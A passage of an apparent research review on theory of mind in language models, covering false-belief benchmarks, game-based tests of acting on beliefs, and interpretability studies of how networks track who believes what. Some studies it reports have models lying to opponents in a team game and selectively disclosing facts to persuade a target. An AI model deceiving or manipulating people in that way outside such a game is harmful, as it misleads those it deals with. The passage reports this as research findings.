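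The study had so few people that it could easily have missed a real difference between GPT-4o and the students. Each student saw only one type of version, and the analysis counted five runs of a model as five participants. GPT-4o did well here but scored 38.5% on the false-belief questions in the table and 9% on the hardest ExploreToM stories. A model may be good at explaining a single remark, as the Strange Stories require, but poor at keeping track of who was present for each event, which the other tests depend on.

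### Right answers with wrong beliefs behind them

A correct answer can also hide mistakes about what the characters know. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box while Bob watches. Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look for the ball in the box, but also answer that Bob thinks Alice believes it is in the basket. Bob didn't see her move it, so he should assume she still thinks it is in the box.

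Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, looked for such mistakes in ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 895 short stories from an existing benchmark called ToMBench. They asked each model to list the facts of a story and what every character believed, then compared its list with a reference list. The score combines precision P, the share of the model's statements that match the reference, and recall R, the share of the reference that the model covers:

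F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

If a model lists 16 statements and 12 of them match 12 of the 24 in the reference, P is 0.75, R is 0.5 and F₁ is 0.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F₁, 0.62, and answered 80.7% of the ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model with 27 billion parameters, came second at listing beliefs but last of nine on the ordinary questions, so the two tests seem to measure different things. GPT-5 has no score for listing beliefs because it judged which statements matched the reference.

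All the models were better at listing what happened than what particular characters believed. In a separate test, they labeled beliefs that the researchers supplied. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best overall, with 86% of labels correct. But when models had to decide whether a piece of information was private to one character, shared by some or known to everyone, none scored above 75%.

Gemini's score of 0.62 depends on the reference lists and the judge, so it doesn't show that Gemini missed nearly 40% of what the characters believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its own lists scored only 0.73 when Bawatneh and colleagues compared them with human ones for 21 other stories. Replacing GPT-5 with a Llama model as the judge raised scores by 0.14 to 0.19. The ranking of the models changed much less, so it is more trustworthy than the scores.

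A reader can sometimes pass a story-based test without simulating anyone's thoughts. So instead of using stories, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash play economic games against opponents in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*.

The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The failures are evidence about how those older models worked and may not apply to the models of late 2026. In October 2026, however, van Duijn and colleagues still wrote that the leading models matched people on many theory-of-mind tests but were brittle when researchers made simple changes to the tests.

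### Whether the models had seen the stories

A model may score well only because its training data included the same story and its answer. Researchers call this data contamination. Strachan and colleagues took their tests from earlier publications, which were probably in GPT-4's training data. Keller and Eisenmann note that critics think this inflated GPT-4's results.

Newly written stories reduce the risk that a model is reciting answers from its training data. GPT-4 still did well on Kosinski's 40 tasks. On ToMBench, which uses questions written from scratch, it scored about ten percentage points below people, who averaged 85.4%. These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 was mostly reciting answers.

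A model could still have learned the usual plot. Psychologists have retold the Sally-Anne story many times with different names and objects, so a new story may test only whether the model recognises the pattern. Claude's remark about a "classic false belief task" suggests that it recognised the pattern and gave the usual answer to a story where de Haan and colleagues wanted a different answer. The low scores of o1-preview and o3-mini on true-belief questions would also make sense if the models had learned to treat the character as mistaken whenever an object moves.

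A 2023 study of eleven models, also led by Max van Duijn, used reworded versions of the standard tests and new stories. On the Strange Stories, models with chat training scored about the same on all versions and did at least as well as children aged 7 to 10, while base models did slightly worse on the changed versions. But on second-order Sally-Anne stories, even models that passed the original sometimes failed changed versions. So learned plots may explain more of the models' success on some tests than on others.

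*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) looks inside Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, and finds that it solves false-belief stories partly by detecting that a representation no longer matches the world. This also counts against pure memorisation, because a model that had stored the answers would not need to do this.

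### What patterns in language can explain

Even without having seen a story or its plot, a model might rely on cues in the wording. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, studied this in 41 models with publicly available parameters, using 192 versions of 12 stories. In one, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David is away in half the versions and present in the other half. The model then continues a sentence such as "David thinks the wine is in the". For each version, the researchers calculated

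log odds = log p(garage) − log p(fridge)

If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.3 and "fridge" 0.1, the log odds are about 1.1. A positive value means the model favours the garage. The value should be higher when David was away, because that is the only case in which he has a reason to think the wine is still there. A model that always favours the garage will be right in half the versions.

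Only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to whether David was present. The best models were correct 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each read one passage. Larger models tended to be more accurate, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

The last sentence of each story used either "thinks" or an action, as in "David looks for the wine in the". The word "thinks" made both people and models more likely to choose the garage, whether or not David had seen the wine move. This may be because people often say "he thinks" when they doubt that he is right, and a model can learn this association from text. The size of the effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the models.

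David's presence, however, influenced people's answers more than any model's. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could fully explain the effect of "thinks" on people, but not how well people take account of what David saw. They suggest that taking account of what he saw is harder to learn from text because it may require a model of the situation and of each character's place in it.

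This conclusion depends on which models the researchers tested. They left out the leading commercial models, whose training is secret and goes well beyond predicting text. Better models trained only on text might close the gap. Still, 14 models were sensitive to David's presence, which shows that models can learn something about who knows what from text. These models were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so people must learn it more efficiently or from other sources.

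### From seeing to knowing

Models may fail the transparent-bag story for a narrower reason than a lack of theory of mind. A reader has to infer that Sam looks at the bag, that she sees through the plastic and that she recognises the popcorn. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, spelled out these steps one at a time to find where models went wrong. They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers from each model for every wording. In one story, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to fill in what she loves eating.

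| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining that the container was see-through made no difference. Mentioning that Anna looked at the container helped, but both models still did worse than chance. GPT-4 solved most of the stories only when the text also stated that she recognised the contents.

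The extra sentence might have helped for other reasons, such as putting more words between the label and the question. But when Anna instead recognised "what it says", meaning the label, GPT-4 scored only 27%. It scored 56% when she "visualizes" the contents, so part of the gain may have come from mentioning a mental state of any kind.

Pi and colleagues argue that GPT-4 was not relying only on resemblance to familiar stories, because the version it passed was no more similar to Kosinski's originals than the versions it failed. Keller and Eisenmann go further and attribute many of these errors to weak knowledge of the world, because a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. The first three rows of the table do not support this explanation, because explicit statements about transparency should have supplied the missing knowledge.

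GPT-4 mainly struggled to infer what Anna knew from what she looked at. Pi and colleagues accept that this inference is arguably part of theory of mind, not just background knowledge. The version GPT-4 passed also nearly gave away the answer, because anyone who recognises ice cream knows that it is ice cream.

People make mistakes on these stories too. Pi and colleagues report that human participants in Strachan's study also did relatively poorly on stories with transparent containers. In a LessWrong forum discussion of Ullman's story, titled *A ToM test popcorn or chocolate*, one reader admitted answering "chocolate". The story may lead readers to this answer because it emphasizes the label and ends with Sam reading it, and readers usually assume that a writer mentions something for a reason.

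If people often fail a story, a model's failure on it does not show that the model lacks an ability that people have. Ullman called his alterations trivial but did not test them on people. Even if people also made errors, GPT-3.5 may fail for a different reason, because a hurried reader can skip the word "transparent" and still know what people can see through clear plastic. Giving people and models the same reworded versions would help to show whether they fail for the same reason. If people also improved only after reading that Anna recognised the ice cream, they had probably missed the same inference as GPT-4. If a reminder that the container was see-through was enough, they had probably just overlooked a word.

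## Tests that require acting on what others believe

Suppose the office worker asks a chatbot where Luis thinks his two o'clock meeting is, and it correctly answers room 4. She then asks where to wait for him, and it sends her to room 9. The chatbot would get full marks on most story benchmarks, because they only test whether it can say what Luis thinks.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will think or do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to that agent. They argue that most benchmarks for language models are broken because they measure only the literal kind. Psychologists assume that a person who correctly predicts someone's behaviour will also use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues found that many models predict correctly and then fail to act on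 it.

### Predicting a partner and playing badly

In the main example, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who makes the same move every time. If that move is rock, the model should almost always play paper after a few rounds. Several open models instead chose the three moves about equally often. A clever opponent cannot exploit this strategy, but it gains no advantage over a predictable one. Yet the same models predicted the partner's next move with more than 90% accuracy.

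Riemer and colleagues measured the cost of such play as regret, the total difference between the reward for the best response, r*, and the reward the model actually received, r:

regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Regret is the difference between the best possible average score and the player's own. Against a partner who always plays rock, paper scores 1 per round and an even mix of moves averages (1 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 0, so the even mix has a regret of 1 per round. Llama-2 70B predicted 96.8% of its partner's moves correctly, but its regret was 0.97 per round, hardly better than random play. Its regret would have been 0.05 if it had played the winning reply to its own predictions.

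Riemer and colleagues then put the prediction into the prompt before the model chose its move. This helped Mixtral, another open model, but its regret was still 0.64, compared with 0.12 for following the predictions. When they told Llama-3 70B what the partner was about to play, its regret was 0.24, while a simple program that learned from past rounds had a regret of 0.08. This failure has little to do with understanding other minds, since a player who knows the partner will play rock can choose paper without any insight into the partner. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds.

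A small reasoning model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. Its regret was only 0.07, though it predicted just 64% of the moves correctly when asked. But its regret rose to 0.91 against a partner whose moves depended on the model's own. Good predictions and good play can each occur without the other.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* also calls this the knowing-doing gap. *DialToM* (2026) cites two other benchmarks, SimpleToM and RecToM, in which models tracked characters' mental states but failed to use them to predict what the characters would do. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers decoded three models' beliefs about an opponent from the models' internal states. A player that responded optimally to those beliefs would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games.

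Some actions fit a model's beliefs by luck, so it is easy to misjudge how well the two match. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reports that a random move is a best response to the player's stated belief half the time in Kuhn poker, a very simple card game, but 12% of the time in Liar's Dice. In situations where the models' moves depended on the state of the game, a Qwen model's moves fitted its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, and an OLMo model's moves 4 points less often. The gap between beliefs and actions is not universal. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that, in most of the games, models that identified their opponent correctly in a reasoning trace were more likely to make the best move.

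### Ask, tell or pass

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, designed a game in which the right move depends on who knows what. The model plays A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. Some or all of the players start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. Nobody can see inside the containers, but everyone in the room notices what goes in and out. The model reads a description of people moving objects and coming and going, then learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can pass without a penalty, or give up half a point to ask a player what is in a container or tell a player what is in one.

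In one scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag. Since B still thinks the bag holds the apple, the model should give up half a point to tell B about the ball. If B had stayed in the room, the model should pass. If the question were for an opponent, the model should either pass or lie.

Ackerman tested 28 models on 26 scenarios, ten times each, with different objects and containers. Ten people also played each scenario once. They came from online groups interested in AI alignment, so Ackerman used their results only to check that the game was clear and playable. Ackerman balanced the scenarios so that a player who always made the same plausible choice would score 50%. Distinctive phrases from the game barely appeared in four public training collections, so the models are unlikely to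 have seen it before.

Ackerman reports that models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks when they had to act without a reasoning trace. In the detailed results, however, GPT-4o chose correctly 90% of the time when it had to judge whether its teammate knew what was in the container. Several recent models matched people at modelling others. GPT-5.2 scored 98% both on judging whether its teammate knew the contents and on telling a teammate's true beliefs from false ones.

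None of the models reliably noticed their own ignorance when they couldn't write a reasoning trace. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box, and A, played by the model, leaves while the others stay behind. A will have to say what is in the box. Someone may have moved the apple, so Ackerman counts asking B as the right action. Without a trace, GPT-5 passed its turn instead. With a trace, it reasoned that the others might have moved things, so it asked B. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored exactly 50% on such scenarios without a trace, the same as a player who always passed.

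But passing can be reasonable here. If B answers honestly, asking earns one point minus half a point, or 0.5. Passing earns p points on average, where p is the probability that the apple is still in the box. To maximize points, a player should ask only if p is below 0.5, and the description doesn't mention anyone touching the apple after A left. With these point values, which Ackerman chose arbitrarily, a model might pass because it thinks the apple is probably still in the box.

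Two control experiments suggest that this is not the whole explanation. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. In the other, models read the normal story but answered a direct question instead of choosing an action. When the test was of a model's own knowledge, the question was whether it knew for certain what the container held, so the penalty for asking was irrelevant. The table shows the average percentage of correct responses from the more capable models without a reasoning trace.

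| What the model had to judge | Action after the story | Action after the list | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 53.2 | 91.9 | 61.5 |
| Its teammate's knowledge | 89.3 | 98.1 | 95.0 |
| Its teammate's true or false belief | 64.3 | 97.4 | 99.7 |

The 99.7% is for false beliefs only, so it isn't directly comparable with the other figures in its row. The models nearly always knew what a mistaken teammate believed, but they often chose the wrong action on the belief task. In many of these errors, they told teammates things the teammates already knew. The list of beliefs nearly eliminated the errors, so these models understood the rules and could work out the right move once they had the information in a convenient form. The list gave little help to most of the weakest models.

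With a reasoning trace, the best models were almost perfect on every task, including the one about their own knowledge. They often used the trace to restate the facts and work out what each player knew, which gave them something like the list in the control experiment. Models failed the self-knowledge task more often when their traces referred to their own character as "you" rather than "I", though models that used "I" very often tended to insist that they knew the answer. The traces also made models better at withholding information and at lying to opponents when a lie would help.

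### More events and more changes of belief

The game also tests whether models track beliefs or react to simpler cues. Ackerman lengthened some scenarios with events that did not change what anyone knew or believed. Other scenarios had the same number of events as a comparison set but more changes in what players knew or believed. For example, a teammate's belief becomes false when someone moves an object while they are away, and true again when someone puts it back.

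Without a reasoning trace, the models that had done well at modelling teammates made more mistakes when there were more changes of belief, but extra events did not consistently affect them. If the length of the descriptions had confused them, the extra events should have lowered their scores too. Ackerman takes this as suggestive evidence that the models update a record of what others know, and that each update uses some of a limited capacity, as in human working memory.

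A model could make some of the same errors by following a cruder rule, without keeping any record of beliefs. For example, it might assume that a teammate is wrong whenever someone moves an object while the teammate is away. Such a model would do well on the simpler scenarios but fail when the object returns to its original place. To exclude this possibility, researchers would need to look inside the network.

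### Choosing the same word without talking

In Ackerman's game, the model can pay to tell someone what they don't know. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) removes that option and makes success depend on each player anticipating the other. In its Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, two copies of a model receive the same list of four words and win if they choose the same one without communicating. The name refers to Schelling points, the choices people tend to make when they must coordinate without talking, such as meeting under the clock at a railway station.

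Each player has a profession. In one game, the first player is a tailor, the second is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other:

- Both know each other's profession. The tailor might choose "fabric" and the surgeon "scalpel", but "stitches" suits both, so they should settle on that.
- The tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor. The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing, so the tailor should choose "scalpel". The surgeon knows that the tailor has this information, and should choose "scalpel" too.
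- Neither knows the other's profession, and both know this. Any word linked to their own work would depend on information the other player lacks, so Rocca and colleagues expect them to choose "bicycle".

Players always know how much the other player knows. Rocca and colleagues ran ten such scenarios in all three conditions and with three prompts. They asked the model only for a word in the first prompt, to think step by step in the second, and to consider what each player knew in the third. This made 90 games for each of 14 models, or 1,260 in total.

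Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly all games where at least one player knew the other's profession, whichever prompt it received. When neither knew, it struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Most other models typically agreed on the expected word in only 20–30% of games when just one player knew the other's profession. When neither knew, most managed 10–30% with the most helpful prompt and almost always failed with the other prompts. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in about 6% of games (1 in 16).

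When only the tailor was informed, failures mostly came from the tailor, who chose "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon knew about the sewing. When neither was informed, at least one player usually chose a word from their own profession. Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the errors in the reasoning traces. In many traces, the model misjudged or ignored what the other player knew. In others, it correctly described what both players knew but still failed to coordinate, another example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind.

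Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so its own word associations may have given it an advantage. The expected answer is also debatable when neither player knows the other's profession. Both can see that "stitches" is related to "fabric" and "scalpel", so they might reasonably settle on it instead. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people, whose choices would show whether "bicycle" stands out.

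### Producing a belief through action

Changing what someone believes is a more demanding use of theory of mind. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the usual story test. They told models what each character should believe at the end, and the models had to produce those beliefs by moving people and objects rather than through conversation.

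One goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room when it is really in the reception. A player can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to the reception. If the player moves the laptop before Olivia leaves, she sees it go and the plan fails. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve beliefs about other people's beliefs.

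Slater and colleagues tested six models on 600 tasks and collected one human attempt at each task from a group of 40 people. For every task, they generated a story that led to the required beliefs and asked the models questions about it. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. The table shows the percentage of false-belief tasks passed in each version, for people and five of the models.

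| | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |
| People | not tested | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions well but did much worse when they had to act, as Riemer and colleagues would expect. GPT-5 did not show this pattern, and achieved the goal even in 74 of the 102 tasks where it had got a question wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may prepare them better for tasks that require acting. Another possibility is that a player can choose the simplest route to a goal, while answering questions about a story requires following whatever events it contains.

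GPT-5's pass rate varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a hospital, than people's did. Slater and colleagues suspect that models may rely on associations with particular words rather than on one general ability. But the standard deviation across settings was only about 4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 2 for people. Each setting had 88 false-belief tasks, so chance could explain much of the difference.

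*EnactToM* (2026) found a far wider gap in tasks where models had to coordinate as embodied agents. On the hard tasks, seven leading models answered 45% of questions about beliefs correctly on average, but none could reliably complete a task. Gemini-Pro answered 63% of the questions correctly and completed 7% of the tasks in single runs. A model can fail such a task for many reasons besides misjudging a belief. Slater and colleagues' version is simpler, since the characters do everything the player directs and nothing else.

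### Persuasion when the other person's mind is hidden

A persuader often has to find out what the other person believes first. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* tested this with a game about policy proposals. Suppose the persuader wants the other player, the target, to choose proposal A, but the target favours C. The target wants faster AI development and doesn't want AI to become less safe, so they would switch to A after learning that A speeds up development and C makes AI less safe. But if the persuader reveals everything, the target also learns the advantages of B and chooses B instead.

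In one experiment, people and OpenAI's o3 tried to persuade a program that responded only to relevant facts. The program answered questions about its knowledge and values but never volunteered anything. When persuaders could see this information from the start, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and people 22%. When they had to ask for it, o3 succeeded 6% of the time, below the 10% expected by chance, and people 29%. The model asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

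In a second experiment, people played the target, with values the researchers had assigned them. When this information was hidden from the persuader, o3 persuaded 51% of targets and human persuaders 34%. The model may have benefited from rhetoric or from people volunteering what they knew. Success at persuading people is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind. Failure to persuade the program isn't conclusive either. The researchers acknowledge that it could reflect poor planning over several steps or unhelpful replies from the program.

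### Whether predictions and explanations fit together

A language model could choose good actions by using a different method for each kind of situation. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's answers came from a single theory. They argue that someone with a theory of mind has a causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. The same causal model should predict what people will do, explain what they have done, and work in settings that look different on the surface.

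In the first experiment, Jason stands next to a box, and a basket is about 50 steps away. He has beliefs about whether each contains apples, oranges or both, and he may dislike one of the fruits. Walking to the basket is worthwhile only if he thinks the box contains nothing but fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o predicted his choice for all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Its predictions agreed better with a formal model that combines beliefs, desires and the effort of walking than with versions that left some of these out. The formal model predicts that Jason will choose the box in 85% of cases, so GPT-4o could have scored well by always choosing the box, but it also correctly predicted some trips to the basket.

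Muchovej and colleagues then moved every case to a film festival. The box became a film starting in 5 minutes, the basket became a film starting in 90 minutes, and the fruits became the genres action and romance. If GPT-4o applied one theory to both settings, its answers should have matched closely. But the correlation between its predicted actions in the two settings was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When it had to infer mental states from an action, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 when it had to infer both together.

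Part of the mismatch in actions might be reasonable, because the settings are equivalent only if waiting another 85 minutes for a film is comparable to walking 50 steps. A person might cross a room for better fruit but not wait that long for a film. This explains the mismatch in desires less convincingly, because choosing the longer walk or the longer wait should reveal a preference either way.

The last test compared predictions with explanations within a single setting. By Bayes' rule,

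p(mental state | action) ∝ p(action | mental state) × p(mental state)

Suppose Jason thinks the box contains only oranges and the basket only apples. A model predicts that he will walk to the basket with probability 0.9 if he dislikes oranges, and 0.1 if he likes both fruits. If the two possibilities are equally likely at first and he walks to the basket, these predictions imply that he dislikes oranges with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. If the model instead answers that he probably likes both, its explanation doesn't come from the same theory as its predictions.

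GPT-4o failed this test in both settings. Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more lenient test, which required only that GPT-4o predict an action when given the mental state it had inferred from that action. GPT-4o scored below the near-perfect level they expected. They conclude that its predictions are unrelated to its inferences, but this result shows only that the two aren't reliably consistent. They tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and newer models may do better.

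### A missing theory of mind or an uneven one

Whether such results show that a model has no theory of mind depends partly on the definition. Muchovej and colleagues require a theory of mind to be coherent, abstract and consistent, so a collection of separate methods doesn't qualify, however often they succeed. Riemer and colleagues define functional theory of mind by results, and accept that an agent could have it without an explicit model of anyone's mind. By Riemer and colleagues' definition, GPT-5 shows a good deal of functional theory of mind in Slater and colleagues' task, but it could still fail Muchovej and colleagues' tests.

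Children also perform unevenly on theory-of-mind tests, so uneven results alone do not distinguish models from people. Ackerman cites research which found that children recognise their own ignorance in a comparable situation only after the age of five, later than many pass the Sally-Anne task. Psychologists treat the two abilities as parts of a theory of mind that develop at different times, so they do not conclude that a four-year-old who passes only the Sally-Anne task lacks one. The models still differ from the adults in Ackerman's study, who did about equally well on all the tasks.

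Adults do not always act well on what they know about others either. In the persuasion game, people who could see what the program knew and valued still failed 78% of the time. In Slater and colleagues' study, people failed 45% of the false-belief tasks, even though the researchers had screened out anyone who could not solve two basic ones. People did unexpectedly badly in a pilot with a text version like the one the models received, so the researchers gave them a visual version instead. If failing to act correctly on knowledge of other minds meant lacking a theory of mind, many of these participants would lack one.

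Muchovej and colleagues chose not to use people as the standard, because a model might have a consistent theory of mind that differs from ours. But this means they have no comparison for the near-perfect consistency they require. If people's predictions for Jason and for the festival also correlated at about 0.5, GPT-4o's result would be weak evidence that it lacks a general theory that people have. A correlation near 0.9 in people would be much better evidence that people apply such a theory and GPT-4o does not.

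## How a model works out what someone else believes

When a model's parameters are public, researchers can search the network for a record of what a character believes and try to change it. Most have focused on attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Each token has a vector, and every layer of the network adds something to it. A layer contains dozens of attention heads. For the token it is processing, a head computes a list of numbers called a query. It also computes a key and a value for each token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head copies:

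weight of a token ∝ exp(query · key / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists, and the weights add up to 1. If there are only two tokens and the expressions in brackets equal 3 and 1, the head takes 88% of its output from the first token and 12% from the second. At the end of the question "Where will Sally look?", a head whose query matches the key for "basket" copies information from that word into the vector that determines the answer.

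### Reading a belief off internal states

Researchers can look for a belief by training a classifier, a simple program that predicts a fact about a story from the network's internal states. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one of their stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement about which milk is in the pitcher follows the story.

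For each attention head, they trained one classifier to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it. Both had the form

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the head's output at the last token, w and b are numbers learned from examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. Many heads revealed whether the statement was true. Most were no better than chance for Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers allowed more than 80% accuracy.

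Whether Noor believes a statement depends on both whether she saw the swap and which milk the statement names. She believes the statement about oat milk only if she missed the swap, and the one about almond milk only if she saw it. A classifier that just adds up weighted numbers can't work out her belief from separate signals for these two facts, so the network must already have combined them to some extent.

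But the classifier doesn't show that the model uses this information. Someone could read employees' ages from a payroll database even if their pay didn't depend on age. To find out whether an internal state affects the answer, researchers have to change that state (a causal intervention) and check whether the answer changes.

Zhu and colleagues therefore selected the heads with the most accurate classifiers and pushed their outputs in the direction that meant "Noor believes this, but it is false". They did the same with a second model, DeepSeek-7B. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly and the percentage of stories for which it got both versions right.

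| | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unchanged | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, changed | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, changed | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Pushing Mistral's heads in random directions had almost no effect, so the direction mattered. DeepSeek's result is less impressive than its false-belief score suggests, because it got more false-belief questions right but more true-belief questions wrong. This is what we would expect if the intervention had simply made the model favour the original state of affairs. That explanation fits Mistral less well, because its score for both versions nearly doubled.

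According to van Duijn and colleagues, later work by Matteo Bortoletto and others found that belief representations are more reliable in larger models and in models with chat training. These findings do not explain how the network works out what someone believes.

### Looking back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process from the story to the answer. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. The question is what one of them believes a container holds. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters, the steps are as follows:

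1. The network gives each person, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are all first.
2. It copies the IDs for Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", next to that drink's own ID.
3. When the question asks about Bob and the bottle, it copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt.
4. Attention heads match these IDs with the ones stored at "beer" and bring back the drink's ID, which means only "first drink".
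5. In later layers, heads use that ID to find the word "beer" and copy it to the last token as the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 lookbacks. In each, the network has put copies of the same label in two places, and an attention head uses the later copy to find the earlier one and the information stored beside it. This is useful because the network processes the story before the question. It can label information in the story, then retrieve what it needs to answer the question.

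The best evidence is an experiment in which the model gives an answer that is wrong for both of the stories involved. In the original story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee. The question is about Carla's cup, so the correct answer is "coffee". In the other story, Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers ran the model on both stories and copied the internal state at the last token from the second run into the first. The model answered "tea" when they copied the state after layer 56, but "beer" when they copied it between layers 34 and 52. In those earlier layers, the copied state represented "first drink" rather than "tea", so the model gave the first drink in the original story. A model that simply associated Carla's cup with a drink would not be expected to answer "beer".

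Some stories also state that Bob can observe Carla. The model then creates another label at that sentence and uses it at later tokens to fetch information about Carla, probably her ordering ID. This lets the model answer that Bob knows what is in her cup.

Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, so it isn't limited to small models. But their main stories are very simple. If Bob misses something, he has no belief about it, and the right answer is "unknown". Unlike Sally, he never holds a mistaken belief. In preliminary tests on stories with false beliefs, the 70-billion-parameter model used similar steps but stored the information in different parts of its internal states. None of the three models answered reliably when a story had three characters who could sometimes see one another.

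### Keeping belief and reality apart

A model that tracks Sally's belief must also keep it separate from the marble's real position. Steele, Wen and Han studied this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), using prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a part of the model's internal state that controlled which colour it named. Changing that part affected answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about Anna's belief, so it held a colour but did not specify whether that colour was the one Anna believed or the real one.

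The choice between belief and reality happened at the last token of the question. The researchers copied the relevant part of the internal state from a sentence about someone's belief into a question about the cup. The sentence concerned a different object in a different colour, but the model always answered with the colour Anna believed the cup to be, never the colour from the other sentence. Removing this part from OLMo-2, another open model, reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

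The study also shows that a classifier can mislead researchers about where a model separates belief from reality. At the token for the colour, a classifier could identify with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, but the part of the state that controlled the colour at that token did not distinguish between the two.

### A small set of important parameters

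Measuring an intervention's effect only on belief questions can also mislead researchers. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that most affected theory-of-mind performance, leaving out those that were also important for predicting ordinary text. Altering as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters, chosen this way, lowered its scores considerably. The average on a set of false-belief tasks and their matched controls fell from 62% to 49% for Llama-3-8B, and from 67% to 43% for Qwen2.5-7B. Altering random parameters had no such effect.

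These figures may exaggerate the typical damage, because Wu and colleagues reported the most harmful alteration they found for each model. More importantly, most models also got worse at a general knowledge exam and at copying text. The altered parameters affect how the network tracks the order of tokens, so a lower score on false-belief stories doesn't show that they contain a theory of mind. Jamba, which handles word order differently, had no comparable set of parameters, and its score rose slightly after the alteration.

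### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

To test whether a mechanism is specific to beliefs, researchers need to compare belief stories with tasks that have the same structure but involve no minds. Sahin and colleagues made this comparison in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some of the analysis in Gemma-2-27B-it.

In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the question is where Alice would go to find it. In the photograph version, someone takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it, and the question is where the picture shows it. The third version is a piece of Python code:

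a = ['D', 'R', '8']
b = a.copy()
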